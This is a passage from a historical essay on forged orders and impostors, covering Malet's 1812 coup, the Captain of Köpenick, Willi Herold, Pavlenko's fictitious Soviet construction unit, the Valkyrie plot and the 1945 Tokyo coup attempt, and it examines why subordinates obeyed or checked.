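Hamel attributes the success to "passive obedience", and Piquerel's speech is very direct evidence for that. Obedience explains the behavior of the lower ranks well, but it explains Soulier and Rabbe less well, because Hulin, Doucet and Laborde served in the same army under the same discipline and behaved differently. Hulin was the only one who asked to see the orders, and he had just heard that he was losing his command. Doucet and Laborde had information that the two colonels lacked, because they worked where the emperor's letters arrived and knew who Malet was.

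There is also little sign that Soulier or Rabbe was afraid to ask questions. Both men described shock, and Rabbe called the news a thunderbolt and said he had lost his presence of mind. The threat of severe punishment for obeying a forged order could not have helped them, because it deters only someone who suspects a forgery.

The influence of the rewards is harder to judge. Soulier stood to gain a general's rank and a bonus, and his letter mentioned a further 100,000 francs for his troops' pay. At his trial he said that two years earlier, as commander of a fort at Barcelona, he had turned down 500,000 francs and a general's rank from the Spanish. Doucet had been offered the same promotion when he grabbed Malet. The money may have made the news more welcome, but anyone who took the offer seriously had already accepted the decree. The cohort's conscripts probably had a simpler incentive, the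 chance to go home.

Napoleon's absence mattered. Dague reports that ordinary letters between Paris and the army in Russia could take a month. Hamel reports that Paris had heard nothing for about two weeks, though this is hard to reconcile with the letters Doucet knew of. By announcing Napoleon's death, as the German plotters of 1944 announced Hitler's, Malet made it seem pointless to check with the emperor. But at four in the morning Malet controlled no office. Hulin, Clarke and the Senate building were in Paris, and a sergeant sent across the city with a question could have stopped the plot before dawn. Soulier could have checked the order through independent routes but did not, so his case is stronger evidence for the obedience claim than that of Fusu, whose query would have gone to the forgers.

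Napoleon was troubled by the explanation that his regime depended on one man. When the news reached him on the retreat from Moscow, he complained, in Hamel's account, that nobody had thought of his wife, his son or the institutions of the Empire. Had he died, the crown should by law have passed to his infant son, the King of Rome. A reader who asked whether the Senate could leave the boy out would have had a reason to stop, even if he had no doubts about the signatures. Checking whether an order is lawful can therefore protect against forgery by accident, but Frochot, a former member of the assembly that wrote France's first constitution, did not make that check.

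Lahorie told the court that such a decree had not seemed strange to him because he had taken part in the coup of 18 Brumaire, which brought Napoleon to power in November 1799. The army, he said, had not quite known what it was doing then either. Officers of that generation had seen a government disappear overnight on official-looking authority, and had benefited from going along with it. Rabbe was loyal to Napoleon personally, so his loyalty did not protect him from the deception once he believed Napoleon was dead.

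### A fragile empire

Whittaker (2007) argues in *Political conspiracy in Napoleonic France* that the officers' readiness to follow Malet without question shows how fragile the Empire was, even among men Napoleon trusted. The obvious objection is that two staff officers ended the plot within a morning, without a battle, and Savary was back at his desk after half an hour in prison.

The two findings are compatible. The officers' silence about the heir suggests that few people would have fought for the dynasty once Napoleon was dead, and the speed of the collapse suggests that he was alive and that people at headquarters could prove it. Both findings are little evidence of how easily the same men would have accepted a forged order that left him on the throne.

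Malet's methods also contributed a good deal to the coup's quick end. One man's indiscretion had ruined his 1808 plot, so this time he confided fully in only one person, a priest who stayed indoors. His commanders therefore believed they were serving a lawful government and saw no need to hurry. Soulier let his men march with wooden practice flints in their muskets, although he had 10,000 cartridges. Dague writes that Guidal was supposed to arrest Clarke and the archchancellor, Cambacérès, who headed the government in Napoleon's absence, but went after Savary because of a private grudge. Laborde later found Lahorie at the police ministry, calmly signing letters to the provinces, while Guidal was having breakfast in a restaurant.

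## Impostors in uniform in Prussia, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union

After Malet's coup, the French war minister made second-hand dealers report who bought military clothing. Wilhelm Voigt, a shoemaker in Berlin, met no such obstacle in 1906 when he bought the parts of a Prussian captain's uniform from several shops. He couldn't find a helmet that fitted, so he wore an officer's cap. He was fifty-seven, had never served in the army, and had spent twenty-seven years in prison for theft, forgery and other crimes.

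### The captain of Köpenick

On 16 October, shortly after noon, Voigt stopped two small groups of soldiers returning to barracks in the north of Berlin. According to *Journalistische Vermittlung und ihre Aneignung* (Müller, 2002), which reconstructs the day from the court's judgment, he told them that he had an "Allerhöchster Befehl", a command from the Kaiser. Ten men followed him onto a suburban train to Köpenick, a small town south-east of the city. He bought them a meal at an inn and then posted them in and around the town hall.

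Voigt had no forged warrant. Schneider (2024), in *The Captain of Köpenick and the Uniform Fantasies of German Militarism*, thinks Voigt chose his regiment with care. The First Foot Guards had their barracks in Potsdam, so he was unlikely to meet his supposed colleagues in Berlin, and as the Kaiser's bodyguard they could plausibly carry a personal order from him.

The soldiers had little choice under military law. Under a standard infantry manual, which Voigt said he knew better than the catechism, recruits had to obey officers from every branch of the army, not only their own. A soldier who questioned a superior faced arrest, or up to three years in prison if he did it in front of others. Any of the ten who asked the strange captain for proof would have risked the prison term, because the other nine were there. They may never have thought about the penalty, since men who have drilled for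 months can obey a captain out of habit.

The police had even less right to ask an officer to identify himself. Under a royal order of 1855, they had to accept his uniform as proof of identity: "He does not need any additional legitimation vis-à-vis the police." Most policemen were former soldiers, because the police recruited men with at least six years' service. At Köpenick, the police, some of them town employees, controlled the crowd for Voigt while he robbed the town.

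Inside the town hall, Voigt met more resistance. The treasurer, von Wiltberg, refused to close the accounts without first speaking to the mayor. Voigt threatened to arrest him and close the accounts himself, and Wiltberg "got to work". The chief municipal secretary, Rosenkranz, a former soldier, also submitted. He later told the court that nothing about the captain's bearing or dress had seemed wrong, but that he had taken the whole thing for either a madman's obsession or a small military exercise.

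The mayor, Georg Langerhans, asked more than once for a warrant. He had co-edited a handbook of Prussian law and, as a lawyer, probably knew that the army had no power to arrest a civilian. Voigt answered, "These troops here are my authorization!" Langerhans then mentioned that he was a lieutenant in the reserve, hoping that a fellow officer would at least give him a reason. Voigt used this to make him promise, on his honour as an officer, not to escape on the way to Berlin. Langerhans had noticed that the uniform broke regulations, and he told his wife that the captain was probably mentally ill. At the trial, Voigt's lawyers asked Langerhans why he had not challenged the uniform, and he said he might have if he had had six weeks to think about it.

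Two of the senior officials in the building therefore suspected that something was wrong but complied anyway. The first section's model assumes that a recipient who exposes a forgery is free to disobey it. Langerhans wasn't, because the armed soldiers outside his door believed the captain was genuine, even if he did not. He was also directing his questions to the man he suspected. Only someone outside the building could have helped him, and Voigt had told the police to stop calls to Berlin from the post office for an hour.

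The mayor and the treasurer were taken under guard to the Neue Wache, the main guardhouse in central Berlin. Voigt left with the cash, which Schneider puts at 3,557 marks, although Müller reports that Voigt gave the treasurer a receipt for 4,000.70. Members of the town council did not try to reach the district administrator and the military commandant's headquarters until after he had gone. Officials at both offices thought the report of a military occupation was a practical joke and were slow to reply. When the carriages reached the Neue Wache, the commandant, General von Moltke, hurried over from his office and apologised to the prisoners. A call to his office that afternoon could have ended the affair if someone there had taken it seriously.

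The impostor at Köpenick succeeded mainly because people deferred to him, and written rules had made deference the safe course for soldiers and policemen. Fear mattered more for the civilians, who were afraid of the bayonets in the corridor rather than of later punishment for impertinence.

### The satire and its critics

Germans laughed for weeks. Within a day a Berlin theatre had put on a sketch in which a squad of soldiers only nodded at the captain's orders. The satirical magazine *Simplicissimus* printed a comic strip in which policemen lie in wait for a suspicious man outside a public lavatory, then stand to attention when he comes out in uniform. The socialist newspaper *Vorwärts* wrote that military "Kadavergehorsam", the obedience of a corpse, had triumphed over common sense. One liberal commentator wrote that human heads are not push-buttons for a bell wire running from the top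 floor to the basement, and asked what would happen if somebody cut the wire or it short-circuited. The journalist Maximilian Harden told his readers to consider how such town leaders would behave during a military coup.

Conservative newspapers blamed the men on duty, arguing that any competent guard commander should have noticed that the false captain's cap lacked a cockade and that he had twisted his sash like a rope. This criticism is fair, but a tidier impostor would have passed the same inspection.

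Historians still disagree about how much the affair proves. Many have taken it as the classic example of German servility. Schneider reports Benjamin Ziemann's opposing view that the theatrical fun that followed shows militarism was a popular role play and not a deep habit of mind. Schneider replies that a swindle, unlike a play, works only if the victims believe it is real, and that people who laughed were flattering themselves that they would have seen through it. He has good support here from Gustav Aschaffenburg, a criminal psychologist of the time, who admitted that con men had fooled him many times. People who laughed at the mayor for obeying could still have obeyed a captain themselves.

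*Vorwärts* went further and wrote that such a thing could happen in no other civilised European state. The newspapers had no comparison to support this, and impostors in the United States later got startling obedience over the telephone, without a uniform. Although its army answered to the Kaiser, imperial Germany also had working courts, an elected parliament and a press that could ridicule the army, so it was not simply an autocracy. Voigt relied on the army's rules about obedience in a civilian office whose own procedures required a warrant, and the officials followed the army's rules instead. This supports the obedience claim for the Prussian army and police, and for civilians dealing with them, but is weaker evidence about the German state as a whole.

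Voigt got four years in prison, and the Kaiser pardoned him in August 1908.

### Herold's paybooks

In the last weeks of the Second World War, a German soldier who had lost his unit risked execution as a deserter. Willi Herold, a nineteen-year-old lance corporal in the paratroops, had lost his when he found a Luftwaffe captain's uniform in a shot-up vehicle near the Dutch border. He put it on and started collecting other stragglers.

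*Willi Herold, the Emsland Executioner*, a video transcribed on sozai.app, gives the most detailed account of Herold's encounters and describes several people who asked for his papers. It is a popular retelling that draws partly on a book by a Major Pantcheff and partly on Herold's own statements, so the details need some caution. Even so, the documentary *The Captain of Muffrika* (Meyer and Kersting, 1997) seems too simple in presenting him as a man whose rank nobody doubted.

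The first person who should have stopped Herold was a major at Ochtrup, who ran a checkpoint for inspecting the papers of scattered soldiers. Herold told him he was the youngest captain in Germany and had lost his men. The major gave him five soldiers and had their paybooks (the booklets soldiers used as identity papers) amended to show that they belonged to Captain Herold's unit. Herold's only document was his own paybook, which gave his real rank, but he now had men whose genuine papers listed him as their commander.

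Herold used his soldiers to avoid having his own papers checked. In Lingen a patrol sergeant asked to see them, and Herold kept him busy with questions while the soldiers held out theirs. In Haren a captain of engineers had the whole group disarmed on suspicion that they were enemy agents in German uniform. Herold complained, had his men show their paybooks, and got them released. The captain was right to be suspicious, but he checked the soldiers instead of Herold.

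Near Lathen a naval officer demanded identification from Herold. Herold said he wasn't carrying any, and the officer called the military police. Then a lieutenant colonel from Meppen walked in, recognised Herold and vouched for him. He had given Herold food and fuel a few days earlier but had never seen his papers either. Herold remembered the episode differently in 1946. He said that a captain asked for his papers, that he refused unless the captain first produced his own, and that the two of them ended up drinking schnapps.

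Fear of a superior explains little in Herold's case, because the major and the lieutenant colonel outranked him and could have demanded his papers at no risk. sozai.app suggests that almost everybody relied on somebody else having already checked. The lieutenant colonel's word seemed to be independent evidence, but it was based on Herold's own performance in Meppen.

The disorder of the war also helped Herold. The obvious way to check his story was to contact the Sixth Parachute Division, to which he truthfully claimed to belong. He asked nearly every official he met where it was, but nobody knew, so nobody could ask the division about him. He also offered to fight when local commanders were short of soldiers. Stragglers probably had an even stronger incentive to accept him, because a man on his own might be hanged as a deserter, while men in Herold's unit had stamped paybooks. The regime's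 terror did help him in that respect, but by making his command a safe place to be.

### The calls about the prisoners

On 11 April Herold came to Aschendorfermoor, a camp in the Emsland, in north-west Germany. Most inmates were German soldiers convicted of desertion, disobedience, theft and other offences. The camp had room for 1,500 men but held about 3,500, because the authorities had moved prisoners there from other camps as the front approached. Some had escaped on the march, and guards had recaptured about thirty.

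Local officials were already arguing about these thirty prisoners. Friedrich Hansen, the judicial officer responsible, was holding them and apparently hoped to leave the matter until the Allies arrived. Richard Thiel, who headed the camps' central administration, and Gerhard Buscher, the Nazi district leader, wanted to make an example of them, but proper procedure required a special civilian court, and none was available. Karl Schütte, who supervised the camp, thought the young captain could solve the problem and took him to the prisoners.

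Herold had five of them shot before Hansen stopped him and told him to get permission from Thiel. Herold spent a long time with Thiel but left without permission. He then went to Buscher, who brought in the Gestapo, and the Gestapo gave permission to execute the thirty. The killing continued for a week. Many other prisoners were also killed, including political prisoners on a list that the camp administration had drawn up.

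Hansen behaved much as a careful official should and sent Herold to a higher authority before letting him continue. But he was asking whether a Luftwaffe captain had any power over the Justice Ministry's prisoners, and the calls that followed concerned the same question. None of these officials seems to have asked whether Herold was a captain. The Gestapo, which wanted the prisoners dead, settled the legal question by giving genuine permission. From then on, Herold's false rank explains who carried out the executions better than it explains why anyone allowed them.

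According to the German notice of the same documentary, *Der Hauptmann von Muffrika* (1996), Herold claimed that Hitler had personally given him his powers. Nobody in an Emsland camp could have checked that in April 1945. But the claim can't have been enough for Hansen, or he would not have sent Herold to Thiel.

The Bundesvereinigung Opfer der NS-Militärjustiz, an association for victims of Nazi military justice, lists a history of the massacre that counts at least 172 murdered prisoners. Other accounts give 195, the number of dead in the camp's cemetery. Remembering My Soldiers' *Emsland Lager II Aschendorfermoor 23 July 2024* (2024) attributes the difference to the British bombing of the camp on 19 April, which killed 23 of the 195.

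A German naval patrol arrested Herold on 30 April. His case went to court on 3 May, but a senior naval judge and an admiral had him released, and he joined a special unit that welcomed him warmly. By then his captain's rank can hardly have been what protected him. In August 1946 a British court sentenced him and six others, including Schütte, to death.

### Pavlenko's construction administration

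Nikolai Pavlenko ran a fictitious military building organisation in Stalin's Soviet Union for years, mostly in peacetime, without a collapsing front or soldiers with bayonets to help him. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk pieced together its history from newly opened archives in *The Pavlenko Construction Enterprise* (Khlevniuk, 2019). IQ.HSE, the research magazine of his university in Moscow, has summarised the findings. Goble (2022) reports that Khlevniuk's 2023 book on fraud under Stalin, *The Corporation of Imposters*, documents widespread corruption in a system that many Russians remember as free of it.

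Pavlenko used forged paperwork to set up his first false unit in 1942. After the war he got papers giving him the rank of major of engineers, and in 1948 he used a counterfeit seal and stamp to create "Military Construction Administration No. 1", supposedly part of the Ministry of Defence. A coal-mining trust in Lvov gave it its first road contract, worth 350,000 to 400,000 roubles. By 1952 it had won 64 state contracts worth 38 million roubles and had branches in 32 towns, hundreds of employees, accounts at the state bank and up to 35 armed guards.

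Only a small circle knew that Pavlenko's military organisation was fake. The other employees believed it was real and took orders from it, and it kept their passports and imposed strict discipline. Outsiders mostly received contracts and invoices from Pavlenko rather than commands, so this is a borderline case of a forged order. But the banks and trusts that dealt with him relied on ministry authority that he didn't have, and asking the ministry would have exposed him.

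Pavlenko gave money and presents, including cars, to officials, heads of bank departments, local police chiefs and Communist Party secretaries. Khlevniuk found that he paid these bribes to get the materials and equipment that his contracts promised him, as managers of real Soviet enterprises also had to do, and not to hide that the unit was false. The men who took them may well have thought they were taking bribes from a genuine unit. The bribes probably still protected the secret, because a police chief who has accepted a car has a good reason not to inspect the giver's papers.

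Pavlenko's customers had a reason not to question his unit's status that had nothing to do with terror. The country badly needed rebuilding, he built good roads on time and within budget, and a manager who asked questions risked losing a reliable contractor. The defence ministry's name also helped him get business, and the paperwork for the contracts was in order. Bank managers under Stalin seem to have checked only that documents were in the proper form, as officials do under the rule of law according to the suspicion claim.

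Khlevniuk argues that Soviet investigators were so busy fabricating political and espionage cases that many economic crimes went unpunished. Repression also helped Pavlenko find accomplices. Many people had bought false papers to hide a dangerous past, and he deliberately hired men with recent criminal records, gave them clean documents and demanded complete loyalty in return. The army had political officers to watch its commanders, but they presumably missed Pavlenko's unit because the army didn't know it existed.

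In 1952 an unhappy employee complained to Moscow, bypassing every local official Pavlenko had paid, and the inquiry that followed discovered that the organisation did not exist. A defender of the suspicion claim can fairly point out that this independent route to the centre worked the first time anyone is known to have used it. But the discovery had taken nearly five years, and it was prompted by a personal grievance rather than vigilance.

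The trial began in November 1954, after Stalin's death, behind closed doors and with no press coverage. Prosecutors failed to prove espionage but won a conviction for counter-revolutionary sabotage, since a successful private company was easier to explain as a plot by enemies. Pavlenko was shot in 1955, and sixteen associates received sentences of between five and twenty-five years. News of Voigt had spread across Germany within days, but Soviet bank managers, who might have learned from Pavlenko's case to ring the ministry, could not read about it in a newspaper. The secrecy also makes it hard to know how unusual he was. His is the only large private company so far known from Stalin's time, but Khlevniuk warns that many of the relevant files are still classified.

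The best defence of the suspicion claim is that a dictator's precautions exist to protect the dictator, and a man who builds roads does not threaten him. Officials might have questioned a forged order to open an arsenal in Moscow much more closely. But Pavlenko kept armed guards in his fake military unit for years, in a state that treated much lesser acts as treason.

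## Orders without authority in Berlin 1944 and Tokyo 1945

Pavlenko never threatened Stalin, so his career doesn't show how an autocratic service handles a forged order aimed at the ruler himself. On 20 July 1944 German army officers sent many such orders in one afternoon. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg had planted a bomb at Hitler's headquarters near Rastenburg, in East Prussia. His fellow conspirators in Berlin used the army's teleprinters to announce that Hitler was dead and that the army was taking power. Hitler had survived with minor injuries, and the coup was over by midnight.

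The conspirators hardly needed to forge anything, because they worked in the Bendlerblock, the Berlin headquarters of the Reserve Army, which trained recruits and sent replacements to the front. They misused the army's real teleprinters to set a real emergency plan in motion, so a recipient who examined only the form of the messages would have found little wrong with them.

### The Valkyrie plan and the orders added to it

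*Coup by Teleprinter* (Jander, 2019) reports that Valkyrie began as a routine plan for mobilising reinforcements quickly, drawn up by General Friedrich Olbricht's army office in Berlin because the army was losing men so fast in the winter of 1941–42. Olbricht, who opposed the regime, extended the plan in 1942 to cover unrest at home, such as a revolt by prisoners of war. Henning von Tresckow, another opponent of Hitler, revised it in 1943, and Stauffenberg took over the work that September.

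Germany had seventeen military districts in 1944. Every Friday their commanders reported the strength and readiness of their Valkyrie units to Olbricht's staff, so the conspirators knew how many troops they could hope to use. A teleprinter order would start the plan. Units would have six hours to get ready, then form task forces and move to objectives named in further orders. Only Hitler or General Friedrich Fromm, commander of the Reserve Army, had the right to start the plan. Fromm knew roughly what his subordinates were planning but avoided committing himself.

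The main lie was in the additional orders, most of which Stauffenberg and his brother Berthold wrote. The first survives in English as Stauffenberg's *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group* (1944). It opens "The Führer Adolf Hitler is dead!" The signatory accuses a clique of party leaders of exploiting Hitler's death to seize power, and says the government has declared martial law and given him command of the armed forces. He passes his powers on to the territorial commanders, puts the Waffen-SS, the police and all party officials under them, and calls discipline the most important requirement of the hour.

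Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben signed the message. He belonged to the conspiracy, so nobody had forged his name, but the army had moved him to its officers' reserve and he commanded no one. No government had declared martial law or appointed him to any post. As with Malet's decree in 1812, the only proof of the sender's powers was the message in which he claimed them. Jander writes that the conspirators hoped Witzleben still had enough prestige for soldiers to accept him.

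A second message ordered troops to occupy telephone exchanges and transmitters, arrest regional party leaders and senior SS officers, and take over the concentration camps. Four more contained martial law decrees. The story about treacherous party leaders made the orders look like a defence of the regime and gave recipients a reason to distrust the people most likely to tell them the truth.

The conspirators had meant to send the alarm in the morning, before the bomb went off. They did so on 15 July, when Stauffenberg took the bomb to a meeting with Hitler but, for reasons that remain unclear, did not set it off. As Heinemann (2020) recounts in *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs*, they had trouble passing the alarm off as an exercise, and Fromm severely reprimanded Olbricht. They could not risk another early alarm, so on 20 July they sent the orders after the explosion. Fromm's irritation over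 an unexplained order probably harmed the coup more than any safeguard in the plan.

### Fromm's call and the district commanders

The bomb exploded at 12.42. Stauffenberg took off at about a quarter past one, believing Hitler dead, and landed south of Berlin two and a half hours later. Heinemann writes that Olbricht's chief of staff, Colonel Albrecht Mertz von Quirnheim, sent preparatory orders from two o'clock, while the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944* has Olbricht and Mertz starting Valkyrie at about four. The later time fits better with Heinemann's own remark that the radio reported Hitler's survival only a little after the alarm, since those broadcasts began at five.

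Before committing himself, Fromm telephoned Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, at Rastenburg, and Keitel told him that Hitler was alive. At about half past four Stauffenberg arrived and reported that he had set off the bomb himself and that Hitler was dead. Fromm refused to take part and declared Stauffenberg under arrest. Stauffenberg, Olbricht and Mertz instead arrested Fromm and locked him in his office.

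Fromm's call to Keitel was a call-back to a man outside the plot, and a general of his rank could make it without seeming insolent. It deprived the conspirators of the one man in the building who could lawfully have launched Valkyrie. But the orders kept going out in his name, and people at Hitler's headquarters long assumed that he was behind them. Fromm had found out the truth, but he was locked in a room and could not tell the men receiving the orders.

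Most district headquarters took some time to decode the messages. By the time officers could read that Hitler was dead, the radio was broadcasting that he was alive. Counter-orders were also arriving from Hitler's headquarters, and most commanders avoided committing themselves.

The broadcast gave them a reason to doubt without having to question anyone. In the first section's invented example, obeying a forgery causes a loss of 100. If a radio report raises the recipient's estimate of the chance of forgery from one in a hundred to one in two, the highest penalty at which he will still check rises from about 0.9 to 90. A district commander with two contradictory orders could also wait, and could later explain the delay to whichever side won.

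General Joachim von Kortzfleisch, who commanded Military District III, which included Berlin, was less cautious. The conspirators summoned him to the Bendlerblock shortly after six. He refused to follow Olbricht's orders and kept shouting that the Führer was alive, and they put him under guard. The general they appointed in his place was of almost no use to them.

Officers in Vienna, Prague and Kassel carried out some of the orders. In Vienna and Prague, troops occupied party offices and arrested party leaders and SS officers. By early evening, however, the coup was faltering there too. Stauffenberg kept trying to persuade the districts that Hitler was dead until five past nine. One of the last messages went to the commands in Bohemia and Moravia, occupied Poland and Denmark.

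The coup went furthest in Paris. General Carl-Heinrich von Stülpnagel, the military governor of occupied France, was one of the conspirators, and his soldiers arrested the SS and Gestapo men in the city. According to Heinemann, preparations to shoot them had begun. These soldiers were obeying their real commander, so Paris is better evidence of how readily the army would act against the SS than of how easily a false telegram could fool it. Others urged Stülpnagel's superior, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, the commander-in-chief in the west, to continue the revolt even though Hitler had survived. According to the popular historian Blaine Taylor, Kluge answered, "Yes, if only the swine were dead!" and refused.

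Lieutenant Wolfram Röhrig, who ran the signals service at the Bendlerblock, began to hold back the conspirators' messages once he had doubts, but he didn't confront anyone. For a junior officer surrounded by generals, working slowly was much safer than asking questions, and it may have been just as damaging to the coup, which depended on teleprinters.

### Major Remer on the telephone

The most important troops in Berlin were the five companies of the guard battalion under Major Otto Ernst Remer, a highly decorated officer with a reputation as a fanatical Nazi. General Paul von Hase, the city commandant and a member of the conspiracy, considered Remer safe despite that reputation. He thought Remer would carry out his orders as long as Remer believed what he heard about the situation.

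Hase's alarm reached Remer shortly after four. Remer briefed his company commanders at five, and soon afterwards the first soldiers left to seal off the government quarter. The order did come from his superior, and Hase would have confirmed it if Remer had rung him, just as Colonel Soulier would have confirmed his order to Captain Piquerel in 1812. Only someone outside that chain of command could tell Remer that the emergency was invented.

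Remer's orderly officer, Lieutenant Hans Wilhelm Hagen, worked at the Propaganda Ministry in civilian life, so he knew where to ask. He grew suspicious early, drove through the cordon to see the minister, Joseph Goebbels, and learned that someone had tried to kill Hitler and that the army was evidently staging a coup. He then took Remer to Goebbels. Hagen's link to the ministry seems to have been a coincidence, not a safeguard the regime had planned.

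In Taylor's account, Remer told Goebbels that Hitler was dead. Goebbels replied that he had spoken to Hitler a few minutes earlier, put through a call to Rastenburg and handed Remer the receiver. "Do you recognize my voice?" Hitler asked. Remer did. Hitler had presented him with a decoration the previous November. Hitler put him in command of all the armed forces' troops in Berlin, and Remer promised to crush the coup. It was about seven o'clock, some three hours after the alarm.

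The call had a weakness as a check on the order because Goebbels placed it, not Remer, so Remer had to rely on knowing the voice. Goebbels was also a leading member of the party whose leaders, in the conspirators' story, were the traitors. If that story had been true, Remer would have been sitting in a traitor's office, listening to someone the traitors had put on the line.

No one disputes that Remer changed sides after speaking to Hitler, but the exact course of his meeting with Goebbels is uncertain because the witnesses had reputations to protect. Taylor takes Goebbels's words from Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who was in the room. Remer insisted in 1990 that he had gone to warn Goebbels of treason, which doesn't fit well with Heinemann's statement that Remer still had doubts when he arrived. The timings come partly from a memoir by Hagen that Heinemann describes as steeped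 in Nazi thinking.

### The regime's slow rescue

Hitler's call stopped the guard battalion from serving the coup, but the battalion still moved slowly. By seven it was clear that the coup's leaders were in the Bendlerblock, a ten-minute walk from Goebbels's residence, yet the first guardsmen did not enter its courtyard until about half past eleven. The SS replacement troops at Lichterfelde, the Gestapo and the Luftwaffe units in Berlin also did nothing to support the regime.

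This is hard to reconcile with the suspicion claim, because all these forces were armed and in the capital, and some existed to protect the regime, yet they stayed passive all evening. Distrust at the top may have made matters worse. Taylor reports that Goebbels could not reach Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, all afternoon, and that he and Speer wondered whether Himmler was in the plot.

Officers on Olbricht's own staff ended the coup in the Bendlerblock. The conspirators had told them, as they told almost everyone, that the army was responding to a putsch by part of the Nazi apparatus. At about nine, Lieutenant Colonel Franz Herber, who was responsible for weapons supplies, demanded that Olbricht explain what was going on and got no convincing answer. Herber and two colleagues, Bolko von der Heyde and Karl Pridun, gathered a group of armed officers. At about half past ten, shooting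 broke out in the corridors. The group overpowered the conspirators and freed Fromm.

Heinemann read the three men's personnel files and found typical staff officers without unusual ideological zeal. He leaves open whether they acted from ambition, loyalty to their oath, disappointment that their chiefs had not trusted them, or fear of being on the wrong side. The suspicion claim predicts the last motive. But Herber put his question to Olbricht about four hours after the radio first reported that Hitler had survived. If fear moved these officers, it made them act on a doubt the broadcasts had already raised.

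Around midnight Fromm announced that a court martial had condemned Stauffenberg, Olbricht, Mertz and Stauffenberg's adjutant to death. He had a firing squad drawn from the newly arrived guardsmen shoot them in the courtyard. Hitler had by then replaced Fromm with Himmler as commander of the Reserve Army, and an order had come from headquarters that nobody was to obey Fromm. The conspirators had called out these guardsmen that afternoon on false authority. The guardsmen may not have known about Fromm's dismissal when they obeyed him, and they saw a colonel general in his own headquarters.

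### What a broken line or a dead Hitler would have changed

The conspirators had planned for General Erich Fellgiebel, the armed forces' chief of signals and a fellow conspirator, to isolate Rastenburg. He was at headquarters when the bomb went off, but according to Taylor, he did nothing to cut the lines after he saw that Hitler was alive. Accounts differ on whether he got a warning through to Berlin. The signals officers assigned to take over the radio in Berlin never arrived, so the conspirators could not appeal to the public or stop the broadcasts that contradicted them.

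Almost everything that went wrong for the plotters that afternoon depended on their failure to cut communications. Keitel could answer Fromm, headquarters could send the districts counter-orders, the radio could report that Hitler had survived, and Goebbels could put Remer through to Hitler. A recipient who doubted the orders did not need to be brave or clever if a source he trusted told him Hitler was alive.

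If no word had come from Rastenburg, more officers would probably have obeyed the plotters' orders, and for longer. Fromm would have had to decide on Stauffenberg's word alone. District commanders would have decoded the telex without also receiving a denial. Remer would have had to weigh Goebbels's word against that of Hase, his superior.

The silence could hardly have lasted, though. Stauffenberg's flight from East Prussia took two and a half hours, so Hitler could have sent a general to Berlin by early evening or gone there himself. The Luftwaffe also had its own signals troops, 400,000 by Taylor's figures, twice as many as the army. Hitler had kept this expensive duplication against the advice of Fellgiebel and Speer, partly because he trusted the air force more. It gave him something like the independent routes described in the first section, so cutting only the army's lines might not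 have silenced him.

Hitler's death would have made a larger difference. Any doubtful officer first wanted to know whether the Führer was really dead, and a call to Rastenburg would then have confirmed it. The orders would still have been forged, since Witzleben would have had no right to command and no clique of party leaders would have seized power. But an officer who had just confirmed the most astonishing claim in the telex would have been much less likely to query the rest. Jander adds that Hitler's death would have freed soldiers from their personal oath to him and brought over several discontented but undecided generals.

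Heinemann goes further and argues that the army would not have moved against a living Hitler under any circumstances. Stauffenberg had always said the same. Jander similarly criticizes the conspirators for relying too heavily on the formula "Orders = Obedience". They did rely on it, but they also knew its limits. If German soldiers had obeyed without question, Hase could have told Remer to help overthrow Hitler. Instead he had to let Remer, a convinced Nazi, think he was protecting the state, and Remer stopped obeying when he no longer believed this.

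### The false division order in Tokyo

In August 1945, a group of War Ministry officers around Major Kenji Hatanaka issued a false order in Tokyo to stop Emperor Hirohito from ending the war. Hirohito had decided to accept the Allied terms of surrender, and radio staff had recorded his announcement for broadcast on the 15th. The officers wanted to occupy the palace, destroy the recording and persuade the rest of the army to fight on.

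Hata (2007), in *Hirohito*, says these men had grown up in an "ethos of unquestioning obedience" to the emperor's wishes. They justified disobeying Hirohito by appealing to the "national polity", meaning an unbroken line of emperors. He was only one member of that line and, in their view, had misunderstood what it required. A subordinate who believes he serves something higher than his ruler can disobey the ruler and still consider himself perfectly obedient.

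They could not obtain a genuine order because the army's most senior generals, including the war minister, Korechika Anami, had signed a written agreement to carry out the emperor's decision. On the evening of 14 August the Second Regiment of the Imperial Guards entered the palace grounds, apparently to reinforce the battalion on duty. Hatanaka falsely told its commander, Colonel Toyojirō Haga, that the revolt had the backing of Anami, the chief of the general staff, and the commanders of the Guards Division and the Eastern District Army. Haga could have exposed the lie by asking any of the four. The most obvious one to ask was his direct superior, Lieutenant General Takeshi Mori, who commanded the Guards Division and was still alive.

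Some time after one in the morning, Hatanaka and three other officers went to Mori's office to win him over. When Mori refused, Hatanaka killed him, and one of the others killed Mori's brother-in-law, who was visiting. Hatanaka then put Mori's official seal on Imperial Guards Division Strategic Order No. 584, which his fellow conspirators had written. The order greatly increased the force occupying the palace and told the Guards to "protect" the emperor, presenting a seizure as a rescue, as the Valkyrie telex had done.

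Soldiers obeyed the order, blocking the palace entrances and disarming the palace police. The rebels detained eighteen people, including radio staff. They also cut nearly all the telephone wires while they searched the blacked-out Household Ministry for the recording. They never found it, partly because they did not understand many of the room names in the old building. The soldiers surrounding the emperor believed they were guarding him, and none of the sentries was in a position to ask him what he wanted.

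Mori's chief of staff, Kazuo Mizutani, was in his own office when Hatanaka killed Mori. Mizutani went with Masataka Ida, one of the conspirators, to the headquarters of the Eastern District Army, the command directly above the Guards Division, and reported the murder. At about three, Ida told Hatanaka that the Eastern District Army was on its way to stop him and that he should give up. Colonel Haga learned that the army did not support the revolt and ordered Hatanaka out of the palace grounds.

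Hatanaka begged the Eastern District Army's chief of staff to give him ten minutes on the radio, but was refused. Just before five he went to the broadcasting studios with a pistol and tried to get on the air. He gave up a little over an hour later, after a telephone call from Eastern District Army headquarters.

General Shizuichi Tanaka, commander of the Eastern District Army, had turned Hatanaka away the evening before. At dawn he went to the palace, told the rebellious officers that they were acting against the spirit of the Japanese army, and persuaded them to return to barracks. The revolt was over by eight. The false order had kept troops in place for most of seven hours after Mori's murder, although Haga had stopped cooperating well before the revolt ended. Not every unit learned the truth at once. Hata mentions men of the First Guards Regiment who were still holding a position under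 Hatanaka's "spurious orders". Hatanaka shot himself late that morning, about an hour before the emperor's broadcast.

### Quick to move and quick to stop

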